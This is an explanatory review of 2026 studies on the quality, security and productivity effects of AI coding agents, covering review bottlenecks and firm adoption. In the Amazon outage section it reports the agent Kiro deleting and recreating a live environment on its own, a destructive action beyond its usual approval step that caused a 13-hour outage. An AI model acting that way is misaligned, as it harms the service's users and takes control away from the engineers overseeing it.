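Some faults go unnoticed for weeks. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) describes a change to Firecrawl, a popular project, in which Devin used an undefined variable. The program failed whenever it reached that line, and 42 days passed before a maintainer fixed it.

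When a bug appears, someone has to work out which change caused it. Version-control tools show who last edited a line, but that edit may have changed only the spacing, and the mistake may be in another file.

Authorship is often mixed, too. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) reports an audit of 325 merged pull requests that the AIDev dataset attributes to agents. The auditor judged 67.1% to be the agent's work, 21.8% to be mixed and 6.2% to be a person's. Code labelled "human" may also include AI suggestions that left no trace. Both errors tend to make agents' code and people's code look more alike than they are.

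Researchers therefore rely on several indirect measures, each with its own weakness.

| Measure | What it counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reverts | Later commits that undo a change | Misses changes that someone quietly rewrote |
| Later bug fixes | Commits or pull requests that repair merged code | Misses bugs that nobody has noticed |
| Duplication | New code that repeats what the project already has | Simple tools miss copies with different wording |
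| Complexity | Nesting, branches and other features that make code hard to follow | Designed for code that people write |
| Security findings | Patterns that a scanner associates with vulnerabilities | Includes false alarms and misses flaws that depend on context |
| Incidents | Failures that disrupt a live service | Companies choose what to disclose |

### Bug fixes after merging

Barnett found that agents' merged pull requests had 1.62 times the odds of a follow-up fix, but the absolute difference was small. In the first half of 2025, 3.68% of 2,012 agent pull requests received such a fix, compared with 2.34% of 4,063 human ones, a difference of about 13 per 1,000. The study counted fixes to the same files within 30 days of merging if a language model classified them as repairing something the earlier change had introduced. About 90% of those positive classifications were correct.

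The timing of corrections may explain part of this gap. The agent that made the original change also opened 69.6% of the fixes to agents' work. A correction counts as a follow-up fix if a developer merges an agent's change within minutes and asks for the correction the next day, but not if the developer makes it during review. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab examined 20 commits in which Devin changed its own merged code and found that 14 continued the original work, either by finishing the same task or by moving on to the next in a series.

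Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed code for longer. They tracked every line that people and agents added to 182 active projects between May 2025 and May 2026, and compared the two groups within each project. Later commits changed or deleted agents' lines at an 11% higher rate than human lines, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But bug-fixing commits changed or deleted agents' lines at a 51% higher rate, which was statistically significant. By 180 days after merging, bug fixes had changed or deleted 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of human ones.

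People made more than half of the bug fixes to code written by agents. When agents' share of a project's code was ten percentage points higher, the odds that a commit in the following month was corrective were about 8% higher, and the increase was similar for commits made by people alone. This doesn't prove that agents' code caused the extra repairs, since a project may also turn to agents when it has a lot to fix.

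Xia and Miller also found that later commits changed agents' lines more often, relative to human lines, in projects that merged a larger share of pull requests without review. This relative rate was about 6% higher for each additional ten percentage points merged without review. But review and five other project characteristics together explained only 6% of the variation between projects.

The bug-fix result depends on how researchers decide which commits are bug fixes. Xia and Miller used file types and keywords in commit messages, and gave unclear cases to a language model. Their labels closely matched a person's on 100 commits. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab ran a similar analysis on 2,802 merged pull requests from 215 projects. Agents' code received corrections at a 32% lower rate than human code when simple keyword rules labelled the commits, and at a 37% higher rate when a language model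 did. Neither difference was statistically significant. The keyword rules made some obvious mistakes, such as counting a commit that only restyled code as a bug fix because its message began with "fix:".

Rahman, Begoug and Shihab also compared how long lines of code lasted, using 88 combinations of reasonable methods. Lines from Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code generally lasted longer than human lines, mostly because of Copilot. The result for Devin depended on the method. When each line counted as independent evidence, 15 of 22 analyses across projects showed that Devin's lines changed sooner than human ones. Only three did after accounting for the tendency of lines in the same project to change together. One pull request contained 41.7% of all Devin's lines, so a study's result could depend largely on what happened to that pull request.

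Comparisons within the same projects found no difference between how long Devin's code and people's code lasted. This is weak evidence that Devin's code lasts as long, because only 31 projects had both kinds, too few to detect a difference smaller than roughly threefold. Xia and Miller's larger and longer study is better evidence on repairs. Together with Barnett's result, it suggests that agents' merged code needed modestly more bug fixes, though labelling commits differently could shrink or remove the difference.

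### Complexity and duplicated code

Studying whole projects avoids having to decide who wrote each line. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Carnegie Mellon University, identified 806 open-source projects that had added configuration files for Cursor, most of them between August 2024 and March 2025. It matched these with 1,380 similar projects that hadn't and compared how much the two groups changed, so that a trend affecting all projects wouldn't count as an effect of Cursor.

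After projects adopted Cursor, warnings from code-checking software rose by 30% and code complexity by 42% relative to what the researchers would have expected without it. Both increases persisted, while the rise in output faded after two months. The effects on quality were stronger in projects where the people who had edited Cursor's configuration files made at least 80% of the commits, which makes it more likely that Cursor was responsible.

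Much of the increase came from having more code. In a separate analysis that accounted for codebase size, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings and raised complexity by about 9%. People still have to maintain the extra code, but a 9% increase is much less alarming than 42%. The results come from early, mostly interactive use of Cursor in small projects, half of which had three or fewer contributors. A company with stricter review and newer agents could get quite different results.

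He and colleagues found no significant change in duplication. Their software generally looked for long runs of matching code, so it would miss a copy of an existing function that an agent had rewritten with different names. In *More Code, Less Reuse*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for such copies using a model that represents each function as a list of numbers, with similar lists for functions that do similar things. For each pull request, they recorded the closest match between a new function and one already in the project.

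In 617 pull requests to the project crewAI, the average score was 0.287 for agents and 0.153 for people, where 1 is a perfect match. This is only one project, and a pull request with more new functions has more chances of a high score. But *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026), which introduces the benchmark *RepoReuse*, also found that agents systematically fail to reuse existing code.

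Reviewers may not notice when an agent's pull request duplicates existing code. In a study of Python projects, Huang and colleagues found that comments on agents' pull requests were, if anything, less angry than comments on people's. If an online shop has two functions that clean up customer input and later changes its rules for discount codes, a developer could update one function and miss the other.

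### Security flaws

About 40% of Copilot's suggestions were vulnerable in an early laboratory test that reports about AI-written code often cite. The test covered autocomplete on tasks that researchers chose because security mattered in them, so the result is weak evidence of how often today's agents add vulnerabilities to real projects.

Studies of real changes disagree. Xia and Miller ran a security scanner on the code before and after each commit. Agents introduced 1.14 times as many security warnings per line of source code as people did, and 1.51 times as many serious ones. They also introduced slightly more known vulnerabilities through the outside packages they added or updated.

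*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) found the opposite in pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025. Only 2.9% of agents' pull requests contained a suspicious pattern, compared with 4.6% of people's, largely because agents less often put passwords and keys directly in the code. Kraishan searched for only eight types of weakness, whereas Xia and Miller used a general scanner and covered later agents. The results also depend on counting pull requests rather than the amount of code. Claude Code had the highest share of pull requests with a suspicious pattern, at 9.5%, but its pull requests were typically about eight times as large as other agents'.

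*The Quiet Contributions* (2026) examined agents' pull requests that projects accepted or rejected without discussion, and found that 98.5% left the number of detected vulnerabilities unchanged. This is reassuring about the typical change, but a single serious flaw can outweigh hundreds of harmless changes.

Liu and colleagues tracked code issues introduced and fixed in 302,600 commits with clear signs of AI involvement. The AI tools removed slightly more minor quality problems than they added, but introduced about 1.5 times as many security issues as they fixed. Of all the issues they introduced, 22.7% were still in the latest version of the code. The share was almost the same for issues more than nine months old, which suggests that problems nobody fixes early tend to stay. The study did not compare these commits with human-written ones, and people who add new features probably also introduce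 more issues than they fix.

An agent reads existing files to learn a project's conventions, and *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) warns that it may copy insecure patterns it finds there. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) found that projects merged many agent-written security patches despite weaknesses in the new code.

Some of these weaknesses have become publicly listed vulnerabilities. Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* had traced 78 such vulnerabilities to AI-written code by 24 March 2026. The monthly count rose from six in January to 15 in February and at least 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. In one of the 78, code written with Claude Code let people gain administrator rights to the application MyTube without logging in.

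The rise may partly reflect how much more code agents now write. Hanqing Zhao, one of the Georgia Tech researchers, told The Register that the true number is probably five to ten times higher because many projects remove the signs of AI use (*Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*). Zhao also warned against assuming that humans wrote the vulnerabilities not attributed to AI, so the count can't show whether agents' code is less secure than people's.

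### Two outages at Amazon

News organisations have linked two outages at Amazon to AI tools, but neither is a clear case of faulty AI-written code.

In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro was working alone on a problem at Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud business. Employees told the Financial Times, as Gizmodo reports, that Kiro's solution was to "delete and recreate the environment". This caused a 13-hour outage that affected a service in part of mainland China.

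Kiro would normally have needed two people's approval, but it had the same permissions as the engineer using it, who had broader access than expected. Amazon calls this "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue" in the Financial Times report *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*. The permissions and the approval process did fail, but tighter permissions would only have stopped Kiro from carrying out a bad decision it had already made. Amazon later made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

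In March 2026, Amazon's shopping site and app failed for nearly six hours, and customers couldn't check out or see prices. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon blamed "a software code deployment". The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reports that an internal briefing linked a wider "trend of incidents" to "Gen-AI assisted changes". The reference to AI was gone from the document by the time engineers met to discuss the problems.

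Amazon disputes the link. In a blog post quoted by Fortune, the company said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that one case, the company said, an engineer followed bad advice that an agent had taken from an outdated internal wiki.

Junior and mid-level engineers at Amazon now need a more senior engineer to approve AI-assisted changes, according to a briefing note quoted in *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*. The rule adds to experienced reviewers' work, and it may not cover every risk, because an engineer who follows an agent's advice but writes the change by hand might not think of it as AI-assisted.

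### When studies find no increase in faults

Several results suggest that agents' merged code is no worse than people's. Copilot's lines last longer, and data from many firms show no significant change in bug reports. Kraishan followed 26,283 merged pull requests for 90 days and found that Codex's were reverted about half as often as those by humans.

| Author | Reverted within 90 days |
|---|---|
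| Codex | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 10.5% |
| Cursor | 11.4% |
| Human | 11.5% |
| Copilot | 12.5% |
| Devin | 14.5% |

Only Codex and Devin differed significantly from people. The measure is rough because Kraishan counted any later commit that looked like a revert and touched the pull request's most-changed file, even though it may have undone somebody else's work. The human pull requests also came only from projects that used agents, while many of Codex's came from other projects. If those projects were less active, they would have had fewer reverts regardless of code quality.

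Careful review can hide a difference between agents and people. Suppose 20 of an agent's 100 changes are faulty and reviewers stop 16 of them. Then 4 of the 84 merged changes are faulty, or 4.8%. If 10 of a person's 100 changes are faulty and reviewers stop 5, then 5 of the 95 merged changes are faulty, or 5.3%. The merged code looks about equally reliable, although the agent submitted twice as many faulty changes and reviewers had to stop about three times as many.

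A short follow-up can miss faults that appear only in unusual conditions. If the shop issues SUMMER 10 once a year, a 90-day study that starts in September will count the fix that breaks it as a success. A short follow-up can also miss differences in agents' favor. In the earlier data that Rahman, Begoug and Shihab reanalysed, agents' lines and human lines changed at almost the same rate in the first 14 days, and the longer survival of agents' lines became visible only later.

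Some measures can't distinguish good code from code that nobody examines. A line may stay unchanged because it is correct, because no one uses it, or because developers are afraid to touch it. Some of the merged performance fixes that Qi and colleagues tested brought no gain, and a fix like that may never prompt a bug report.

Agents may also be as reliable as people on the work they receive. But developers often give them small, well-defined tasks, so even an accurate finding of equal defect rates wouldn't show that agents could take over harder work without causing more faults.

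## Why more code has not brought as much more software

In 2026, two teams of economists, one studying developers on GitHub and the other studying firms, found that finished software increased far less than code did. Repairs alone seem unlikely to explain the gap. Agents' merged code seems to need only modestly more repair than people's, so if repairs were the only obstacle, a company whose developers wrote twice as much code might finish nearly twice as much software.

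### From commits to releases

Demirer and colleagues used data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who never did, had a similar amount of recent activity, and had opened a pull request on the same date a year earlier. They needed this comparison group because people often try a new tool at the start of a busy period, which would make a simple before-and-after comparison misleading. They used year-old records because by 2025 many developers who seemed not to use AI were probably using it privately, which would have hidden part of the effect.

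The table shows the estimated gains in weekly output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. The last column gives the rounded sum of the effects of all three tools.

| Weekly output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Unattended agents | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,630% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% | 290% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 180% |
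| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 150% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 50% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | – | 30% |

The 30% gain in releases leaves out unattended agents. These agents can't publish a release themselves, so the researchers didn't estimate an effect for them. But people may well release more software because these agents wrote some of it. Interactive agents allow a fairer comparison between commits and releases. They raised commits by 109% but releases by only 20%.

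More verbose code might explain some of the rise in lines, but it can't explain why commits rose so much more than releases. Developers adopting AI tools during busy periods wouldn't explain much either. Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on two tools without AI. GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, had no lasting effect on commits, and Docker, which packages software, raised them by 23%. Even if busy periods caused all of Docker's 23%, a similar bias would account for only about a fifth of the 109% increase.

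These figures are averages of each developer's percentage change, not the change in total output. If one developer goes from one commit a week to two and another goes from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but total commits rise by only 11%. Interactive agents also raised commits more among less active developers, by 217% in the least active quarter and 62% in the most active quarter. A company with full-time developers should probably expect a gain closer to 62%.

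The releases row also covers fewer developers than the others because it includes only those who had made a release shortly before adopting the tool. For Claude Code, that was 2,800 of about 17,300. This difference in samples is unlikely to explain the drop from commits to releases, because the drop also appeared when the researchers estimated the effects separately for more and less active developers.

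The gain in releases was 29% for people who adopted Claude Code and close to zero for those who adopted Codex or Copilot's interactive agent. Claude Code may have been the better tool, or it may have attracted more skilled developers. The study can't separate these two explanations.

Demirer and colleagues also checked whether more software was reaching the public. Developers were adding 30,000 to 50,000 new iPhone apps to Apple's store each month until early 2025, and about 100,000 by April 2026. But together, each month's new apps received no more ratings in their first three months than before. The share with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have time to find them.

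### A model in which people set the limit

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by modeling software as built in layers, from lines of code up to releases. Each layer combines the output of the layer below with new effort, such as reading, testing and deciding what to include. How much extra code helps depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one of these inputs can replace the other. If it is high, extra code can make up for a shortage of review. If it is near zero, extra code adds little without more review, just as a car factory with a fixed supply of bodies gains nothing from extra wheels.

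Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25, which is fairly close to the car factory. If both inputs have equal weight, the output of one layer is

*Y* = (0.5·*X*⁻³ + 0.5·*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

where *X* is the output of the layer below and *H* is human effort. The exponent of −3 comes from the elasticity: (0.25 − 1)/0.25 = −3.

Suppose *X*, *H* and *Y* all start at 1, and agents then double *X* while people put in the same effort. The first term falls from 0.5 to 0.0625, the sum in the brackets falls to 0.5625, and *Y* rises to about 1.21, so doubling the code raises output by about 21%. As *X* grows without limit, the first term approaches zero and *Y* approaches 1.26, so more code alone can't raise output by more than 26%.

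The equal weights are only illustrative. The weights that best fit the data are about 0.75 for *X* and 0.25 for *H*, which allow larger gains at a single layer.

| Upstream output (*X*) | Gain in *Y*, equal weights | Gain in *Y*, fitted weights |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles | 21% | 43% |
| Triples | 24% | 53% |
| Rises tenfold | 26% | 59% |
| Grows without limit | 26% | 59% |

But code must pass through five of these layers before it becomes a release, and each one shrinks the gain. With the fitted weights, a tool that only wrote code, even in unlimited amounts, would raise final output by about 9%. Autocomplete, which does little more than write code, raised releases by 10%.

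That match provides limited support for the model because Demirer and colleagues chose the elasticity and the weights to fit autocomplete's results. They used autocomplete because it affects only one layer, but the 0.25 therefore comes from developers who adopted Copilot in 2022, before coding agents existed. They call the model highly stylized and its results suggestive.

Interactive agents raised releases by 20%, more than twice the model's 9% limit for a tool that only writes code. This is presumably because they also help with later stages, such as preparing pull requests. The 26% limit applies to one layer where human effort stays fixed, so it would also stop applying if agents took over that effort.

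A company can also move people to the stage that limits output. If *X* doubles and *H* rises by half, output in the equal-weights example rises by 68%, compared with 21% from doubling *X* alone.

### What happened inside firms

Public GitHub data can't show how a company organizes its software work. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026), the Harvard economists Chen and Stratton used records from Jellyfish, which sells software for analysing the work of engineering teams. The records combine coding activity with calendars, AI use and Jira tasks, so they could follow work from the first line of code to a finished task.

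Chen and Stratton compare firms that adopted AI tools at different times. If one firm adopts agents in March and another in September, the second firm shows roughly what would have happened to the first without agents between March and September. This works only if the two would otherwise have changed in similar ways. Chen and Stratton argue that timing often depends on how long security checks, legal approval and small trials take, which has little to do with how fast a firm is growing. That is plausible, though a firm expecting a busy year might also speed up the approval.

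Chen and Stratton updated the paper in November 2026, using newer data from different firms. Woodruff (2026) summarizes the new version in detail in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*. The table lists the two sets of results separately.

| After firms adopted agents | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Firms studied | 718 | 655 |
| Data end in | March 2026 | August 2026 |
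| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Review time | Increased | +56.1% (submission to approval) |
| Resolved issues | No significant change | +13.7% (borderline significant) |

In August, Chen and Stratton ruled out a rise of more than 12% in resolved issues, but their November estimate is slightly above 12%. Newer models, the different set of firms, or the extra months of data might explain the change. It is no longer safe to say that agents have had no measurable effect on finished work. In both versions of the paper, though, finished work grew much less than code.

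The earlier AI assistants, which mainly suggested code, had much smaller effects. In the August version, they raised lines of code by 12% and pull requests by 5%, but neither increase was statistically significant. In an early summary of the research, Jellyfish said pull requests were moving through companies faster. The long wait for review seems to have begun with agents.

Firms didn't use the faster coding to shrink their workforces either. In the August version, Chen and Stratton found no effect of agents on total employment and could rule out a fall of more than 2.9%. Their estimate for engineers alone was much less precise and couldn't rule out a fall of as much as 13.8%.

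Chen and Stratton explain the results with a model in which AI changes both the quantity and the quality of the code that reaches reviewers. Reviewers get more changes, and each one may need more correction. In the model, firms can respond by moving people from coding to review. According to Woodruff, the November version estimates that coding labor fell by 22.7% and review labor rose by 43.4%. If total labor stayed the same, developers went from spending about twice as much time coding as reviewing to splitting their time almost evenly.

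Bug reports per developer didn't change significantly in the November version. Woodruff had expected overloaded teams to approve changes without reading them, and now thinks review is slow because it is still effective. That may be too generous, because firms that pay to analyse their engineering are probably better run than most, as Woodruff concedes, and the number of bug reports is a poor measure of how serious the bugs were.

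### Too many changes, or poorer ones

A review queue can grow because more changes arrive or because each one takes more work. Suppose a team's reviewers can manage 120 rounds of review a week, and its 100 weekly pull requests need an average of 1.2 rounds each. Agents raise the weekly total to 130 pull requests. If the new ones are as good as the old, the average stays at 1.2 rounds, so the reviewers still finish 100 a week and the other 30 join the queue. If the average rises to 1.5 rounds, they finish only 80, fewer than before the team had agents.

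Chen and Stratton found signs of both problems. In the August version, a larger share of changes needed revision and reviews involved more comments, as one would expect if the drafts were worse. Larger pull requests are unlikely to be the reason, because the average pull request grew by only about 6% (lines of code rose by 30% and pull requests by 23%). Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-generated article about the August version, reports that requested changes per pull request nearly doubled and concludes that poor drafts matter more than volume.

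The labor estimates in the November version suggest that review labor grew mainly because there were more pull requests, rather than because each one took more work. Firms had 35.7% more pull requests and used 43.4% more review labor, or about 6% more labor per pull request. This calculation is rough, because the two estimates may not cover exactly the same work. Reviews took 58.5% longer once started, but that may include time spent waiting for the author to reply.

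More comments don't necessarily mean worse code. Answers to Rahman and colleagues' survey suggest that reviewers may be stricter when they know AI wrote a change. Poor drafts would also cause trouble mainly before merging. Kraishan found that agents' merged pull requests needed no more follow-up work per line than people's, although other studies found more bug fixes for agents' merged code.

In either case the work piles up at review, so poor drafts are consistent with the bottleneck explanation. But they change what a company should do about the bottleneck. In the invented example, clearing all 130 pull requests takes 30% more review capacity if the drafts are good and about 63% more if they are poor. Improving the drafts could therefore save as much reviewing as hiring people would add.

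Hiring also takes time to help, because new employees have to learn the code first. In the November version, people who already knew the code did 82.8% of reviews. About 79% of the firms had adopted AI review tools, but people still did most of the reviewing.

### Stricter rules about who can approve

Some of the delay may come from company policy. One engineer told Chen and Stratton that their company began requiring senior approval for all AI-generated code after AI-generated commits caused outages. Amazon introduced a similar rule for its junior and mid-level engineers. If many firms introduced such rules soon after adopting agents, review would slow down even if the code were no worse and reviewers had time to spare.

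This was one account among 21 interviews, so it doesn't show how common such rules are. In another interview, a junior engineer said that only one senior engineer could approve changes to the project and looked at the junior's work about once a week, which would have caused delays with or without a new rule.

In the November figures, the wait for a reviewer rose by 59.9% and the review itself by 58.5%. A rule that restricts who can approve a change should mainly lengthen the wait, so approval rules probably aren't the whole explanation. They could still be part of it, because a senior engineer may also ask for more changes than a colleague would, which would lengthen the review.

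It's debatable whether delays like this count as an effect of agents. If a company tightens its rules because agents caused outages, the delay is partly an effect of using agents. But if it was going to tighten them anyway, Chen and Stratton's method would wrongly attribute the delay to agents.

### What issues and releases fail to count

Perhaps output has grown more than these studies can detect. A resolved issue can be a corrected spelling mistake or a month's work. Chen and Stratton tried to allow for this by using machine learning to predict how long an engineer would need for each issue. In the August version of their paper, the average predicted time didn't change, so firms don't seem to have switched to fewer, larger tasks.

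That check can't detect whether developers do each task better. Jellyfish suggests that developers may use the time they save for extra testing, more careful reviews or repairs to old code, none of which necessarily resolves more issues. A developer with an agent might also fix a small problem without creating an issue for it. In the shop's case, someone who noticed the bug in the gift-card field could have an agent fix it in the same pull request as the discount code, and Jira would still show one resolved issue.

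Counting releases has a different weakness, since it doesn't measure how much each release contains. A project that publishes a new version on the first of every month makes 12 releases a year whether each contains five improvements or 50. Demirer and colleagues' 20% figure could therefore understate how much more software people received.

Still, these weaknesses have little in common, and both measures grew much less than code. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) reports a similar gap in 2025 data on more than 10,000 developers from Faros AI, which also sells engineering analytics. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests but completed only 21% more tasks, and their reviews took 91% longer. Their pull requests were also 154% larger, unlike those in Chen and Stratton's data. Teams that use AI heavily may differ from others in many ways, so this is weaker evidence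 than a comparison of firms before and after adoption.

Review may not be the only thing holding output back. Jellyfish also lists gathering requirements, making design decisions, testing, deployment and coordination between teams. If a product manager can specify only ten features a month, developers can't deliver twenty, however quickly colleagues review the code. The longer waits for approval are good evidence that review has become a constraint, but if that constraint were removed, another might limit output instead.

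### How much faster developers work

Agents may increase the amount of code without saving developers much time. A trial by METR seemed to support this. Between February and June 2025, experienced open-source developers worked on tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

That result is now out of date. METR began a new trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the original group, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones. The confidence intervals ran from 38% less to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones, so AI may have made no difference to either group's speed.

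The true savings were probably larger. METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

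Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would save 10% of the time on six of them and 90% on the other four. The average saving is 42%, but if the developer submits only the first six, the trial measures 10%. METR also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people from taking part. Developers who ran several agents at once also had trouble recording how long each task took.

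METR has since tried giving everyone the same task, so that people can't choose which work to submit. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains a language model. Those who used Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. This pilot compared two AI models on one research task, so it can't show how much time AI saves compared with working by hand, but it suggests that the results from early 2025 are a poor guide to current tools.

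The slowdown METR originally found and Demirer and colleagues' results conflict less than they seem to. The gains Demirer and colleagues measured were smallest among very active developers, who are more like the people in METR's trial. They also found that Claude Code's effect rose sharply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late November 2025, months after the trial ended. And people can make more commits by working longer hours or choosing easier tasks, without finishing any given task sooner.

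Review can hold back a large gain only if developers save time. The later evidence suggests they probably do, but the exact amount is unknown, and increases in commits or lines of code shouldn't be used to measure it.

### Firms that are still adapting

The benefits of new technology often come late because companies have to reorganize around it. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied AI in American manufacturing with data from 2017 and 2021 and found that productivity and profits fell at first and rose later, a pattern economists call a J-curve. The early losses were concentrated in older businesses. A software company can change how it works more easily than a factory can, so its dip might be shorter.

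The economist Demirer holds a similar view of software. Interviewed by Eastwood in *AI boosts worker productivity*, Demirer blamed workflows that companies designed before AI, and recommended smaller teams and more people at the later stages, such as merging and releasing. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 executives across the economy and found that many firms use AI, but most use it only shallowly, chiefly by paying for subscriptions. The researchers think revenue has lagged behind productivity because it takes time to arrive.

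If slow adaptation is the main problem, output should catch up as firms reorganize. The shift of labor from coding to review suggests that some have started. The larger rise in resolved issues in Chen and Stratton's November version is also consistent with reorganization, although better models could have caused it on their own. The slow-adaptation explanation is hard to test early, because its supporters can attribute any disappointing result to firms needing more time.

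It also overlaps with the bottleneck explanation, since moving people to review is one way of adapting. The two explanations differ on how far adapting can go. Woodruff reports that Chen and Stratton simulated the next five years under two assumptions. If review continues at its current pace, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as quickly as coding does, output rises by 341.4%. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the first result and the 26% limit in the production formula both arise because more code eventually stops helping if review can't keep up.

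AI developers may be the firms furthest along in adapting. METR spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

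METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that AI R&D was moving at 1.1 to 2.9 times its earlier pace, depending on the method. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's researchers said they found most informative. Research on AI models also differs from ordinary software work. A researcher can often check an experiment by looking at a score, while a change to a shop's checkout needs approval from someone who knows how customers use it.
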